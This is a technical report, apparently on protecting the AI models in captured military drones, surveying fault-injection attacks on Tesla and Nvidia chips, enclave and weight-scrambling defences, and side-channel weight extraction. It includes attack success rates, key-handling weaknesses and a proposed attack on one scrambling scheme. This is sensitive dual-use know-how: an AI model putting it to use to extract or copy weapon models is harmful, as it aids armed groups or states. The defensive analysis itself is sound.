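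The researchers' tools cost about 600 euros, according to *Students bypass advanced protection of Tesla cars*, a Slovenian news item from Računalniške novice. It also says they recovered a video with GPS coordinates that the car's previous owner had deleted. The 600 euros exclude labour, and Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2024) reports that the researchers spent several months tuning their home-made hardware. Keysight argues that any professional laboratory could easily do the same with commercial equipment. The company sells test equipment and so has an interest in saying this, but its opinion fits the other evidence. Keysight was also surprised that a chip with this job had no protection against faults.

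Some of the data remained encrypted even after the team gained root access, and Tesla's own file formats made the rest slow to work through. Keysight lists some of Tesla's proprietary material among what the team extracted, but does not list a working copy of the driving model.

The team then turned to the next version of the computer, which Tesla introduced in 2023. In *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues found that much the same attack worked and that Tesla had added no new countermeasures. They counted 292 successes in 60,083 attempts on a single chip, or about one in 200. At about 33 attempts a second, the average wait for a success is about six seconds. A thousand attempts take half a minute and have about a 99 per cent chance of at least one success. The low success rate gives little protection, because a captor can restart a stolen computer as often as it likes.

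Tesla protects the weights separately from the rest of the software. The car downloads them in encrypted form, along with their key, which is also encrypted. A dedicated security processor unlocks the key, and the weights are then decrypted inside memory that belongs to the AI accelerator. They never leave that memory in readable form. This design would suit a drone well, but Kühnapfel and colleagues list the weight key among the things an attacker can extract, because it passes through ordinary memory in readable form at one point. The chip's own deepest keys seemed safe, as they stay in slots that the cryptographic unit can use but no program can read. The team advises designers to use such slots wherever possible.

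With the weight key and the encrypted file, an attacker could decrypt the weights on any computer. The slides describe this as a threat to the weights but do not report anyone using the weights to drive another car. The team says independent researchers can use the same access to investigate accidents or look for inputs that deceive the model. A captor studying a drone would also look for inputs that deceive its model.

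This supports encrypting weights separately, as Tesla does, since root access alone did not expose them. It also shows that one careless step can undo a good plan. A drone maker would normally depend on the same kind of chip as Tesla and have fewer engineers to catch such mistakes.

### What has held on newer chips

The results on the X2 and on Tesla's 2019 and 2023 computers concern particular chips, and most drones now being designed will use later chips. Some newer evidence is encouraging, but some shows that old chips are getting easier to break.

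The X2 belongs to the latter group. In December 2025 a researcher told the CCC's congress about a flaw in the boot ROM that affects every X2. According to CCC's *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain*, he had started in 2024 with a headset that its maker had made useless by switching off the activation servers. He used fault injection on a development kit to read out the start-up program, where he found a mistake he could exploit through the USB port. The same method worked on Tesla's older Autopilot hardware.

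So one difficult attack on one board led to a far easier attack on all the others. The same thing had happened with the X1, the chip in the Nintendo Switch. Researchers used faults to extract the start-up program from its boot ROM, then found a software flaw in it. MITRE's *TID-220*, an entry in a public catalogue of threats to embedded devices, notes that Nintendo could fix that flaw only in newly made consoles. Keeping a boot ROM secret therefore protects the owner only until someone reads it, and a sponsor could pass a method like this on to an armed group.

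The researchers who published flaws in newer Jetsons found mistakes in software, so they did not need to induce faults. In 2025 Nvidia patched a weakness in the recovery mode of its Jetson and IGX Orin platforms that could be exploited only with physical access, according to heise online's *AI platforms*. In March 2026 the US National Vulnerability Database listed another weakness, in the start-up software of Xavier, Orin and Thor, that could let someone with physical access run code and read data (*CVE-2026-24154*, 2026).

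In May 2026 Kaiser found a third flaw, in a start-up script on the same three generations. Secure boot accepted the script because Nvidia itself had supplied it. The flaw gave Kaiser root access while the enclave was still answering requests for the disk key, so he requested the key and got it. The attack did not expose the chip's own secrets, and Kaiser calls the design of the disk encryption sound. By the time ONEKEY published the advisory on 3 September, Nvidia had fixed the flaw in all its main software lines except one that serves only Thor modules.

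A patch for a flaw in the encryption or start-up check protects only the drones the owner still has, because a captor will not install it on those already lost. An owner that learns of such a flaw should assume that the captor can read every unpatched drone it holds, including those it could not open when it captured them.

These software flaws are only weak evidence that Nvidia's countermeasures against faults work. Orin and Thor may resist glitching, but researchers may also have attacked the software because it was easier, or glitched the chips successfully without disclosing it.

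Other new chips have fallen to fault injection. In December 2025, Ledger's *Is Your Smartphone's Hardware Safe?* described how the company's security team took complete control of a recent smartphone processor. Ledger sells devices for storing cryptocurrency keys and gains when people distrust phones, but the chip's maker, MediaTek, did not dispute the attack. Particle.news' *Ledger Discloses Unpatchable Boot-ROM Flaw in MediaTek Dimensity 7300* reports that each attempt took about a second and succeeded 0.1 to 1 per cent of the time, so an attacker would wait an average of 2 to 17 minutes. MediaTek replied that such attacks were out of scope for a consumer-grade chip. According to VPNCentral's *MediaTek Dimensity 7300 flaw can expose Android PINs and wallet data*, MediaTek says it gave phone makers patches in January 2026, but Ledger places the flaw in the boot ROM, which no patch can rewrite.

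MediaTek's answer is a fair description of what it sells. A buyer who puts a consumer chip in a weapon is relying on a part whose maker never promised that it would protect its contents from someone who captured it. The same may be true of many commercial boards in attritable drones.

The most encouraging case for defenders is the Xbox One. Microsoft released the console in 2013, and numerous attempts to break it failed for over a decade, according to TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked*. In March 2026 the researcher Markus Gaasedelen showed how he had broken it. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) reports that he needed two precisely timed faults in succession and had to build his own tools to see what the chip was doing. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One* puts the search at between about 100,000 and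 several million restarts. The attack works only on the original model.

Twelve years is far longer than cheap attack drones go without a redesign, although some large drones, such as the Reaper, have been in service longer. The comparison makes the defence look somewhat stronger than it is, because the Xbox's attackers were mostly enthusiasts who publish what they find. A state laboratory would have had more money and would have kept its success secret. Still, the console shows that a company can make a mass-market chip far harder to glitch than the X2 if it plans for hostile owners from the beginning.

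A drone maker can also add a separate chip that only guards keys. Infineon, a German chip manufacturer, announced one for Jetson Thor in June 2026, according to Semiconductor for You's *Infineon advances Physical AI security against quantum-era threats* (2026). Quantum Computing Report's *Infineon Integrates Certified OPTIGA TPM into NVIDIA Jetson Thor* says that the chip keeps keys apart from the main processor and that the system takes fingerprints of the operating system and the model's weights. These are the vendor's claims, but such chips do go through independent certification, which ordinary processors often do not.

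These chips have also been broken. Hériveaux (2022), in *Triple Exploit Chain with Laser Fault Injection on a Secure Element*, describes attacks on a family of small security chips from the American company Microchip. Ledger's team broke one version with a single laser fault and its successor with two, and Microchip then revised the chip. Hériveaux found three more weaknesses in the revision, partly because Microchip had changed only the built-in program and kept the same silicon. A state could obtain the laser equipment needed, but a repair shop could not. Even if the separate chip resists attack, it must give the main processor a key or decrypted data for the drone to fly, and the main processor must then protect it.

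### Obfuscation, once the captor can read the code

A captor who obtains the decrypted files has the program code as machine instructions, the form a processor runs. A tool called a decompiler turns these back into something close to the original source code, without most of the names and comments. Bittner and colleagues read the X2's start-up program with Ghidra, a free decompiler from the American National Security Agency (NSA).

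Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is much harder to follow. For example, a drone might commit to a target once its model's confidence passes a threshold. In ordinary decompiled code, this rule is one comparison and one jump, and an analyst who finds it has found the threshold. An obfuscating tool can cut the code into fragments, run them in an order that depends on a changing number, add branches that never execute, and compute the threshold from several pieces just before use. The analyst can still find the rule, but it takes more work. The obfuscated code also runs more slowly and uses more memory.

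Obfuscating the code is mainly useful against a captor who wants to understand the drone, say to jam it or to learn what it does when it loses its target. A captor who only wants to run the software on its own drones can copy the obfuscated program whole. Obfuscation hinders that captor only if it has to adapt the code to a different camera or flight controller.

Disguising a model's weights does little to protect them, because they are already meaningless to a human reader and a captor can use them without understanding them. The disguised weights must also still work. For example, two successive layers of a model might compute y = B·f(A·x), where x is the input, A and B are tables of weights, and f is a simple function that acts on each number separately. The owner can shuffle the rows of A with a permutation P and undo the shuffle in B, which gives B·Pᵀ·f(P·A·x). Since f treats every number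 alike, the shuffles cancel and y is unchanged. The stored numbers look different, but the captor's copy works just as well. A thief can use the same trick to make a stolen model look unlike the original.

Obfuscating weights mostly means hiding the file's format and the order of the calculations. Tesla's proprietary formats slowed the TU Berlin team in this way. The delay lasts only until somebody works out the format and writes a converter. The unobfuscated weights also have to reach the processor when the model runs, and a captor with root access can copy them there.

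Emproof is one of the companies that sell obfuscation to drone makers. *Protecting Europe's drones from being captured, cracked or copied* (IO+, 2026) reports the claims of its business development director, Andreas Thull, who spoke at a Dutch technology event. He claims that Emproof's tool transforms a finished program "completely" without changing its behaviour, adds 10 to 20 per cent overhead, and protects AI models stored on a device. He also says the company already has a customer in automotive braking. Use in brakes, if confirmed, is some reassurance that the tool does not break the programs it changes, but it does not show how long those programs would resist a skilled analyst. Thull gave no figure for that, and a buyer should ask for one, preferably from a tester the vendor did not choose.

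AI tools could make obfuscation less useful, because it protects software mainly by making analysis slow and tedious. A language model can work through decompiled functions one by one, suggesting names, summarising what each does and identifying those that probably handle the camera. It makes mistakes, but an analyst who has the drone's computer can test its suggestions by changing an input and watching the output. Non-specialists, such as technicians in a front-line unit or an armed group, would probably gain most, since an expert can recognise a standard tracking routine without help.

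The Russian-speaking hackers who stole a drone vision kit from its manufacturer used Anthropic's Claude and recovered the system's architecture within days, so attackers on drone software already use these tools. But a development kit is about the easiest material possible, because it is made for customers to understand, and nobody timed a second team doing the job without AI. There seems to be no public measurement of how many hours the tools save on obfuscated drone software. Measuring this would take an experiment in which comparable analysts work on the same program, with and without obfuscation and with and without AI.

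For now, owners would do better to rely on encryption than on obfuscation. No known computer can decrypt a well-encrypted file without the key, even with AI, but a captor who has an obfuscated program has all of its code, and better tools shorten the time it takes to understand. Obfuscation still makes sense for the parts of the code that reveal tactics, such as thresholds and the behaviour after losing a target. If the owner changes those often, delaying a captor by a few weeks may be enough.

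## Keeping the AI model secret while it runs

Encryption protects the weights in storage, but the machine has to hold a readable copy while the model runs. Designers have proposed several ways to keep a captor from getting that copy, and most of them slow the drone's vision.

### One memory for two processors

In a desktop computer, the graphics card has its own memory. On a Jetson and many other small boards, the main processor shares its memory chips with the AI accelerator (the graphics chip or similar unit that does the model's arithmetic). Sharing saves space and power, but it leaves the weights in memory that the operating system controls, where a user with root access can normally read anything.

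Naskar (2026) tested this on a Jetson AGX Xavier in *TESSERA*, an April preprint. Naskar loaded two image classifiers and a small language model with ordinary AI software, located their weights in the shared memory, and read them from a separate program. All three copies matched the originals byte for byte. The method exploited no flaw, since the board was working as designed.

In the test, Naskar already had root access, and nothing on the board protected the models. An owner can configure the operating system to block this kind of read, but a captor who can replace the system's core can also remove the restriction.

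Still, the result means that encrypting only the model file won't protect it if the developer leaves the operating system open. A captor with root access could copy the model once the drone's program decrypts it.

On a shared-memory board without further protection, most captors can therefore get the weights only if they get past secure boot, which blocks root access. Kaiser's 2026 start-up flaw gave attackers root access on the Xavier and two later generations, and Naskar's test starts with that same access.

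A laboratory can also attack the device's memory. Researchers have read the memory of consumer devices by tapping the connections between the memory chips and the processor, or by cooling the chips so that they keep their contents for a while after the power goes off. Secure boot doesn't stop either method, because neither needs the operating system.

### The whole model in an enclave

A protected enclave is a part of the processor that the rest of the system cannot read. Arm chips, including those in Jetsons, switch between an ordinary mode and a secure one, and the hardware blocks the ordinary mode from a reserved stretch of memory. Even a program with root access gets an error if it tries to read that memory. An owner could keep both the key and the decrypted model in the enclave, so that the drone's ordinary software would pass in a camera frame and receive only the model's output.

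Running the whole model in the enclave is simple and gives strong protection, but it is very slow because the enclave usually cannot use the graphics chip. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) puts the slowdown at up to 50 times. *TensorShield* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports times for ResNet18, a common image classifier, running entirely in the enclave of a HiKey960, a development board with a phone processor. It took 0.3 seconds to process an image 32 pixels square and 3.8 seconds for one 224 pixels square. A drone flying at 20 metres a second would cover 76 metres in 3.8 seconds, and drones usually need images larger than 224 pixels square to find a vehicle. A modern Jetson has a faster processor, but its graphics chip is faster too, so the owner would still give up most of the board's speed.

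Enclaves also have little memory. Sun and colleagues had 64 megabytes of secure memory on the HiKey960 and 32 on a Raspberry Pi. An owner can reserve more, but that leaves less for the rest of the system. In Naskar's example, a 2-gigabyte enclave on an 8-gigabyte phone leaves 6 for everything else. A small recognition model needs far less than 2 gigabytes, but an onboard language model of the kind the DronDoc team planned might need that much.

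A drone that compares the ground with a stored map every few seconds could perhaps tolerate the delay of running its AI model in an enclave, but one steering at a moving lorry could not.

### Hiding part of the model and scrambling the rest

Most of a model's layers either perform large multiplications, which take nearly all the computing time and use nearly all the weights, or apply simple functions between them. Researchers therefore run most of the multiplications on the graphics chip and keep a small remainder of the work in the enclave. Some designs hide chosen layers in the enclave and leave the others exposed. Others expose every layer in scrambled form and correct the results in the enclave.

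Scrambling works because multiplication distributes over addition. Suppose a layer multiplies a table of inputs X by a table of weights W. The enclave adds a secret table R to the weights and gives the graphics chip only W + R. The chip computes X(W + R), which equals XW + XR. The enclave then subtracts XR to get XW, so the chip never sees W.

If R is completely random, W + R reveals practically nothing about the weights. But *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that computing XR then takes as many multiplications as computing XW, about mn², so the enclave might as well compute XW itself. Designers therefore choose an R with a regular structure. If R is the product of an n-by-r table and an r-by-n table, with r small, the enclave needs only about 2mnr multiplications. For n = 768 and r = 2, that is 192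 times fewer. The same regular structure also helps an attacker, and most of the later dispute is about this weakness.

*TensorShield* hides only some of a model's weights. It scores each group of weights by multiplying two factors. The first is how much the group contributed to the model's learning. The second is 1 minus the similarity between the owner's model and the public model it was built from, judged by which parts of an image drive their answers. A group that behaves the same in both models scores near zero, because a captor can download the public version. The system hides the highest-scoring groups first and stops when a simulated thief does hardly better than it would against a fully hidden model.

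Hiding about 8 per cent of the weights was enough for ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100, a standard benchmark of small pictures in 100 categories. On the HiKey960, the protected model took 0.12 seconds for the smallest images and 0.86 seconds for 224-pixel images, compared with 0.3 and 3.8 seconds when the whole model ran in the enclave. But for the larger images it gained this speed by scrambling the sensitive weights and sending them to the graphics chip, so its security there depends on how hard the scrambling is to undo.

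*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026), a preprint from China's National University of Defense Technology, presents ConvShatter, a method for protecting models that slide small filters across an image. ConvShatter subtracts a mixture of random filters from each real one, adds decoys and shuffles the order. The graphics chip applies all the filters, and the enclave, which knows the mixture and the order, puts the result back together. The paper reports about 70 per cent of the speed of its baseline, which already divides the work between an enclave and a graphics chip. The preprint deserves caution, because its abstract still contains a note to fill in the real overhead figure.

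*LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) instead removes a little from every layer. It breaks each table of weights into components, ranks them by strength, and removes the strongest few, four by default. The damaged weights stay on the device, and a small add-on supplies what is missing, but only with restoration keys held in the enclave. The model performs as before when the keys are available, but an image generator tested without them produced meaningless pictures. The overhead was under 1 per cent, though the team timed only the middle part of the generator because the whole did not fit on the phone.

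*LoREnc* seems better suited to protecting a stored model than a running one, because the running model has to use the restoration keys in every calculation. If the graphics chip does that work in shared memory, a captor with root access to the drone can read the keys there. If the enclave does it, the low overhead reported on a phone may not apply.

A stronger guarantee slows the model more. *Amulet* (2025) scrambles the whole model and offers a proof that the scrambled weights reveal nothing about the originals. The scrambled model takes up to 4.8 times as long to run as an unprotected one on a graphics chip. In the worst case, a detector that handled 30 frames a second would drop to about six, which may still be enough to follow a vehicle.

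### Rebuilding a model from its exposed part

Zhang and colleagues tested five published designs that hide only some of a model's layers and found that the exposed layers were still useful to a thief, contrary to what the designs assumed. In their attack, the thief downloads the public model from which the owner started, copies the exposed weights into it and keeps the public values wherever the owner has hidden something. The thief then retrains this hybrid on images labelled by the protected model, using less than 1 per cent as many images as the owner used for training.

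For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, the stolen copies recognised the following shares of test pictures.

| What the enclave hides | Accuracy of the thief's copy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.6% |
| The last layer | 70.1% |
| The first four layers | 78.0% |
| The largest 1 per cent of weights | 74.8% |
| A random fifth of the layers, with the others rescaled | 79.3% |
| The simple functions, with the other layers scrambled | 78.5% |
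| The whole model | 15.4% |

The scrambling in the second-to-last row failed because the thief could compare the exposed weights with the public model and recover 95 per cent of them. Zhang and colleagues attribute the general weakness to the owner training the whole model before dividing it, which leaves traces of the private data in every layer.

Their own design, TEESlice, separates the secret part before training instead of after. The owner leaves the public model untouched, adds small new pieces, trains only those and keeps them in the enclave. Because the exposed part is a public file, a captor learns nothing from it. On the same test, the thief's copy reached 10.9 per cent accuracy. Over twelve tests, the copies averaged 1.23 times the accuracy of copies made against a fully hidden model, compared with 3.8 to 4.3 times for the five older designs. The owner has to plan for TEESlice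 before training, whereas *TensorShield* works on a finished model.

The 15.4 per cent in the bottom row is low partly because the attacker had only 500 images, which is 1 per cent of CIFAR-100's training set, or five per category. A captor with a working drone and combat footage can gather far more, and would get a better copy even if the enclave hid everything. Hiding weights therefore helps most against a captor short of labelled images, such as an armed group, and least against a state with its own image archive.

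The newer scrambling methods have not lasted long. ArrowCloak, published in 2025, was a response to an attack that matched scrambled weights to public ones. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences for AI on mobile devices, reports a claimed 6.5-fold improvement in protection from ArrowCloak. The enclave spent about 41 per cent of the running time undoing the scrambling. In August 2026, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* described a way to break ArrowCloak by exploiting the regular structure of its secret table.

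A month later Zhou and colleagues broke ArrowCloak and two other recent methods with a single attack, Collapse. They showed that seven published schemes rest on four tricks: changing a few scattered weights, adding a regular table like the R above, rescaling columns and shuffling columns. They also proved that any combination of the four, in any order, reduces to one formula, so adding more of the same tricks still gives a scheme of that form.

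Collapse treats each column of weights as an arrow. Rescaling changes the arrow's length and shuffling changes its place in the list, but neither changes its direction, and altering a few weights barely changes it. The added table does change the direction, and the enclave replaces that table regularly so that an attacker can't accumulate evidence. But each replacement gives the attacker another view of the same weights. Four views are enough to identify the added part and subtract it, and a captor can collect them just by leaving the drone switched on. The remaining arrows point nearly the same way as those in the public model, which reveals their original order. A little retraining, again with at most 1 per cent of the training data, corrects the lengths.

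Zhou and colleagues also propose two tricks that mix rows and columns, and report that these reduce the copies' accuracy to about what a thief could achieve without seeing any weights. They tested the tricks only against the existing version of Collapse, not one adapted to the new scheme, and explicitly do not claim general security. Their tests used language models and one image classifier, so the figures do not transfer directly to a drone's detector.

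*MirageNet* reports that stolen copies reached only 0.56 times the accuracy of a copy made without any access to the weights, compared with 1.14 times for GroupCover, an earlier method. The 0.56 figure overstates the protection. A thief can always discard the scrambled weights and start from the public model, so scrambling can't truly push the ratio below 1. It fell below 1 in the test because the thief used the scrambled weights when ignoring them would have worked better.

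The algorithm in the preprint also appears to have a weakness, because it subtracts the same mixture M from every filter in a layer. If W₁ and W₂ are two of the owner's filters, the graphics chip receives W₁ − M and W₂ − M. A captor could subtract one from the other to get W₁ − W₂, the exact difference between the original filters. Doing this for the whole layer would leave only M to find. Zheng and colleagues do not list this attack.

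In *LoREnc*, Ahn and colleagues retrained the damaged image generator as an attacker would. On a score of how well pictures match their descriptions, the original model got 0.267 and the damaged version 0.118. Retraining on 1,000 samples raised the score to 0.159, and retraining on 100,000 raised it to 0.231, recovering about three quarters of the loss. The researchers consider this still far below the original, and they claim only practical resistance, not that the protection is unbreakable as a cipher is expected to be. That claim is fair if the attacker has only 1,000 images, but weak if the attacker is a state.

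No public attack on *TensorShield* is known, and its security figures come from its own developers. Owners who rely on any scrambling method also have to allow for undiscovered attacks, because a captor can store the scrambled weights in case someone finds one later.

### Which layers of a detector are worth hiding

None of these tests used a drone's target detector, so this example applies the reasoning of Sun and colleagues to one, using invented numbers. An owner downloads a public detector that has 10 million weights and recognises 80 types of everyday object, then retrains it to find eight types of military vehicle from the air.

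| Part of the detector | Contribution to learning | Difference from the public model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layers, which find edges and textures | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.018 |
| Deep layers, which recognise shapes | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Final layer, which names the vehicle | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 |

The detector needs its first layers, but they pick out simple features such as edges, which look much the same in holiday photographs and in drone video. Training therefore hardly changed them, and someone who captures the drone can download almost the same weights.

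The final layer has the highest score because the owner had to replace it, but it is so small that a captor could train a new one with a modest set of labelled pictures. A layer that turns 256 numbers into scores for eight vehicle types has 256 × 8 weights plus eight constants, or 2,056 values in all. This is why hiding only the last layer gave so little protection in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

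The deep layers hold information that a captor cannot easily get elsewhere. They were trained on many thousands of labelled aerial images, and they encode what a tank looks like from above, half under a tree, through a cheap camera. They also largely determine the detector's blind spots, which a captor needs to know to deceive the owner's drones.

If hiding 8 per cent of the weights were enough, as it was for ResNet18, the owner of a detector with 10 million weights would have to hide 800,000. At four bytes each, these would take up 3.2 megabytes and fit in a 32-megabyte enclave, whereas the full 40 megabytes would not. Nobody has shown that 8 per cent is enough for a detector. It may well take more, because aerial images differ greatly from the photographs used to train most public models, so training on them probably changes more layers. For the same reason, TEESlice might reduce a drone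 detector's accuracy, although it did not do so in tests on ordinary pictures.

Hiding the deep layers does nothing to protect the list of vehicle types and the confidence thresholds, which usually sit in the program code.

### Decrypting inside the accelerator

Naskar addresses the memory problem by changing the chip. The Tessera design keeps the weights encrypted in shared memory even while the model runs. A small decryption unit between the memory and the accelerator decrypts each piece as it arrives. The readable weights exist only briefly, in the accelerator's internal memory, which the hardware blocks the main processor from reading. The key travels from the enclave to the decryption unit inside the chip and never enters shared memory. Tesla's driving computer already decrypts its weights in a similar way, but it let the key pass through ordinary memory.

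Decryption normally adds a delay, and Tessera avoids most of it by starting before the data arrives. The unit combines the key with the memory address of each piece of data to produce a stream of random-looking bits, which it then uses to decrypt that piece. Because the stream doesn't depend on the data, the unit can compute it while the memory is still fetching. On the Xavier, a fetch took 43.2 nanoseconds and the cipher 16.8, so the stream would be ready in time. Naskar projects that Tessera would reach 98.4 per cent of the memory's peak rate. A unit that waited for the data before starting would reach only 72 per cent of full speed.

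Nobody has built the chip, so Naskar timed the cipher in software on ordinary processors instead and calls the modelled speeds idealised upper bounds. The design, as described, also numbers the data in 64-byte pieces, but the cipher produces 16 bytes at a time and needs a separate number for each 16-byte block. Otherwise, parts of the stream will repeat and leak information. This is easy to correct, but a manufacturer would have to check the rest of the design just as carefully.

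Naskar estimates that the extra circuitry would take up less than 0.02 per cent of the area of a Jetson Orin chip. But a drone maker cannot add it to a chip it buys, so Nvidia and its competitors would have to decide to include it. Nvidia already encrypts memory in the H100, a data-centre graphics chip that has its own memory and normally sits in a guarded building.

Naskar also excludes from the threat model fault injection and leaks through power use or emissions. The design needs a verified start-up because trusted firmware sets the rules that keep the main processor out of the accelerator's memory. A captor who could repeat the TU Berlin team's Tegra X2 attack on such a chip could run their own firmware without those rules and read the decrypted weights from an ordinary program.

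## Copying the model from electrical emissions or from its answers

A captor who cannot read the model's weights from memory still has a computer that uses them. The chip draws slightly different amounts of power depending on the numbers it handles, and the drone acts on the model's outputs. Researchers have used both kinds of evidence to copy neural networks without reading the memory.

### How power use gives away a weight

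A chip stores numbers as bits, and its circuits draw a little current when a bit switches between 0 and 1, so the current depends on the data. The current also produces electromagnetic emissions, which a probe near the chip can pick up. Engineers call this kind of leak a side channel, and in the 1990s researchers began using side channels to find the secret keys in smart cards.

The method carries over to neural networks because a chip cannot multiply all of a filter's weights by their inputs and add up the products in one step. It keeps a running total, called a partial sum. If wᵢ is a weight, xᵢ the input it multiplies and zᵢ the total so far, then

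zᵢ₊₁ = wᵢ·xᵢ + zᵢ, starting from z₀ = 0.

A captor who feeds in its own images knows x₀. To find w₀, it guesses a value, calculates the total the chip would then hold, and predicts the power draw for each of many images. The right guess gives predictions that rise and fall with the measured power draw. The captor then knows z₁ as well and can move on to w₁.

Researchers mostly use two rules to predict the power draw. Under the Hamming weight model, it depends on how many 1s the new total contains. Under the Hamming distance model, it depends on how many bits change when the new total overwrites the old one. Suppose a register holds 9, which is 1001 in binary, and the chip adds 2 × 3. The register now holds 15, or 1111. The Hamming weight is 4, but the Hamming distance is 2, because only the two middle bits changed.

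In a toy example, the first weight is 3, and the captor knows only that it is 2, 3 or 5. The captor feeds in four inputs, measures the power in arbitrary units, and counts the 1s that each guess predicts.

| Input | Measured power | 1s if the weight is 2 | 1s if it is 3 | 1s if it is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 7.2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 6.0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
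| Correlation with the measurements | | 0.35 | 0.996 | −0.08 |

Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two series move together, so 3 is clearly the best of the guesses tested. A guess of 6 would have scored the same, because doubling a binary number shifts its 1s without changing how many there are. The captor would have to break that tie at the next weight, where a wrong total would make the predictions inaccurate.

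Real attacks need far more than four measurements, because the rest of the chip is working at the same time. They are still feasible because the captor can test one weight at a time. A 16-bit weight between −5 and 5 can take about 35,000 values, so guessing two weights together would mean choosing among more than a billion pairs.

The captor also has to know the network's structure, meaning the number, type and size of its layers. This is usually the easier part. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia and Xiao (2021) used a $3 sensor to work out the detailed layout of networks from the magnetic field around a graphics card's power cable.

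### From microcontrollers to the Jetson

The concern about neural networks dates from *CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018). The researchers attacked small networks on two microcontrollers, simple chips of the kind found in household appliances. They recovered the number of layers, the size of each layer and the type of simple function between them from power use, emissions and timing. They also recovered weights to a precision of about 0.01. Once they knew the network, they could reconstruct its input from a single measurement.

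Microcontrollers are easy targets because they do one calculation after another. A graphics chip does hundreds at once, and each adds noise to the signal of the others. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) say they were the first to extract weights from a graphics chip. They attacked two of Nvidia's Jetson boards.

On the Jetson Nano, an older board, the researchers recovered 9,564 weights and related constants from the first two layers of EfficientNet, a common image classifier. They used up to 20 million measurements, which took ten days to collect and another day or two to align in time. On the newer Orin Nano, they recovered 316 weights from the first layer in about two days, using up to 3 million measurements. In both cases, the network had random weights instead of trained ones.

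After that, calculating each weight took five or six minutes. At that rate, a model with five million weights would need about 57 years of computing, or three weeks on a thousand similar machines. Horvath and colleagues considered a full copy beyond their own means but within those of a well-funded company or state. They expected the deeper layers of the 16-bit network on the Nano to need no more measurements than the first layers.

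The attack was harder on the Orin Nano, which uses 8-bit weights and adds up four products in one instruction. From the second layer on, an attacker therefore has to guess four weights together, with 4.3 billion combinations. The researchers proposed ways to reduce this number but did not show that they work in deep layers. They reported the attack to Nvidia, which acknowledged it and recommended that users prevent physical access, but the owner of an attritable drone cannot do that.

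In *Kraken* (2026), Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, part of the same team, returned to the Orin Nano and attacked its Tensor Cores, the specialised circuits that most modern networks use. They improved their predictions by modelling a whole group of 32 parallel calculations instead of one. Because a filter slides across the image, the chip uses each weight many times in a single run, and combining those uses reduced the number of measurements needed. But the target was a two-layer test network, and the attack relied on knowing the preceding weights.

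Hardware that does more in parallel seems to make it harder to copy a model from its electrical emissions. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier attack on a highly parallel accelerator that worked only for filters with one input channel and one output channel, whereas real detectors have dozens or hundreds of each.

### Why a network is harder to copy than a key

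None of these attacks recovered a whole trained network. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), including three of the *BarraCUDA* researchers, investigated whether the method could do so at all. They gave a simulated attacker ideal conditions: it knew the network's structure and received the exact, noise-free Hamming weight or Hamming distance of every partial sum for each image. The attacker worked forward from the first weight and, unlike in much earlier work, had to build on its own results, including any mistakes.

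For comparison, the researchers ran the same kind of attack on AES, the standard cipher for encrypting stored data. The table gives the number of noise-free measurements that yielded either the AES key or a network as accurate as the original.

| Target | Layers | Weights | Measurements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES key | | 16 bytes of key | Fewer than 10 |
| Small image classifier | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
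| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet18 | 21 | 11 million | Over 200,000, without success |

The exact weights were much harder to recover. Even 150,000 measurements were not enough to recover all of them for the eight-layer network. The attempt on ResNet18 used about 2,400 GPU-hours, worth more than $5,000.

The number of layers mattered far more than the number of weights. VGG-11 and ResNet18 have about the same number of weights, but ResNet18 has nearly twice as many layers. Within VGG-11, the second layer needed about 500 measurements, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000.

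Qaiss and colleagues trace this to the network's purpose. A cipher scrambles its input so that every intermediate value looks random, which gives an attacker varied data for testing guesses. But a classifier has to turn thousands of different pictures of a lorry into the same answer, so the values in its deeper layers vary less and less, and many are zero. If a weight's input is zero in every image, the weight never affects the partial sum, so no number of measurements will reveal it.

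Photographs like those the network was trained on worked better than random images, probably because they produce more variety in the deep layers. A captor would therefore want pictures of the kind the drone normally sees. Networks with random weights, such as the one in *BarraCUDA*, were poor stand-ins for trained ones. The values in their deep layers either overflowed or shrank towards zero, and extraction failed completely in those layers.

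The other obstacle is rounding. A 16-bit floating-point number keeps only about three significant decimal digits, so the gaps between neighbouring numbers grow with their size. The closest such number to 0.1 is about 0.09998, and the next one up is about 0.10004, but near 8 the gap is about 0.0078. If the partial sum is already 8 and the input is 1, adding either weight gives 8.1016 after rounding, so the predicted power draw is the same for both guesses. The running total tends to grow along a filter, which makes this more common. In the study, the share of images on which neighbouring guesses became indistinguishable rose from about half at the second weight to nearly all at the end of long filters.

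Noise makes copying the model much harder. Qaiss and colleagues added random noise to the small network's measurements. The noise was in the same units as the bit counts, which cannot exceed 16 for a 16-bit number. With a standard deviation of 4, the attacker needed about 200,000 measurements for a working copy. With 8, the attacker needed about 400,000, and with 16, 800,000 were not enough.

To find a realistic noise level, researchers recreated the *BarraCUDA* experiment in simulation and raised the noise until the success rates matched the original's, which gave a standard deviation of 850. At that level, 12.24 million measurements of a trained EfficientNet yielded only 33.9 per cent of the first layer's weights and 1.74 per cent of the second's, so recovering even a single layer takes more than ten million measurements.

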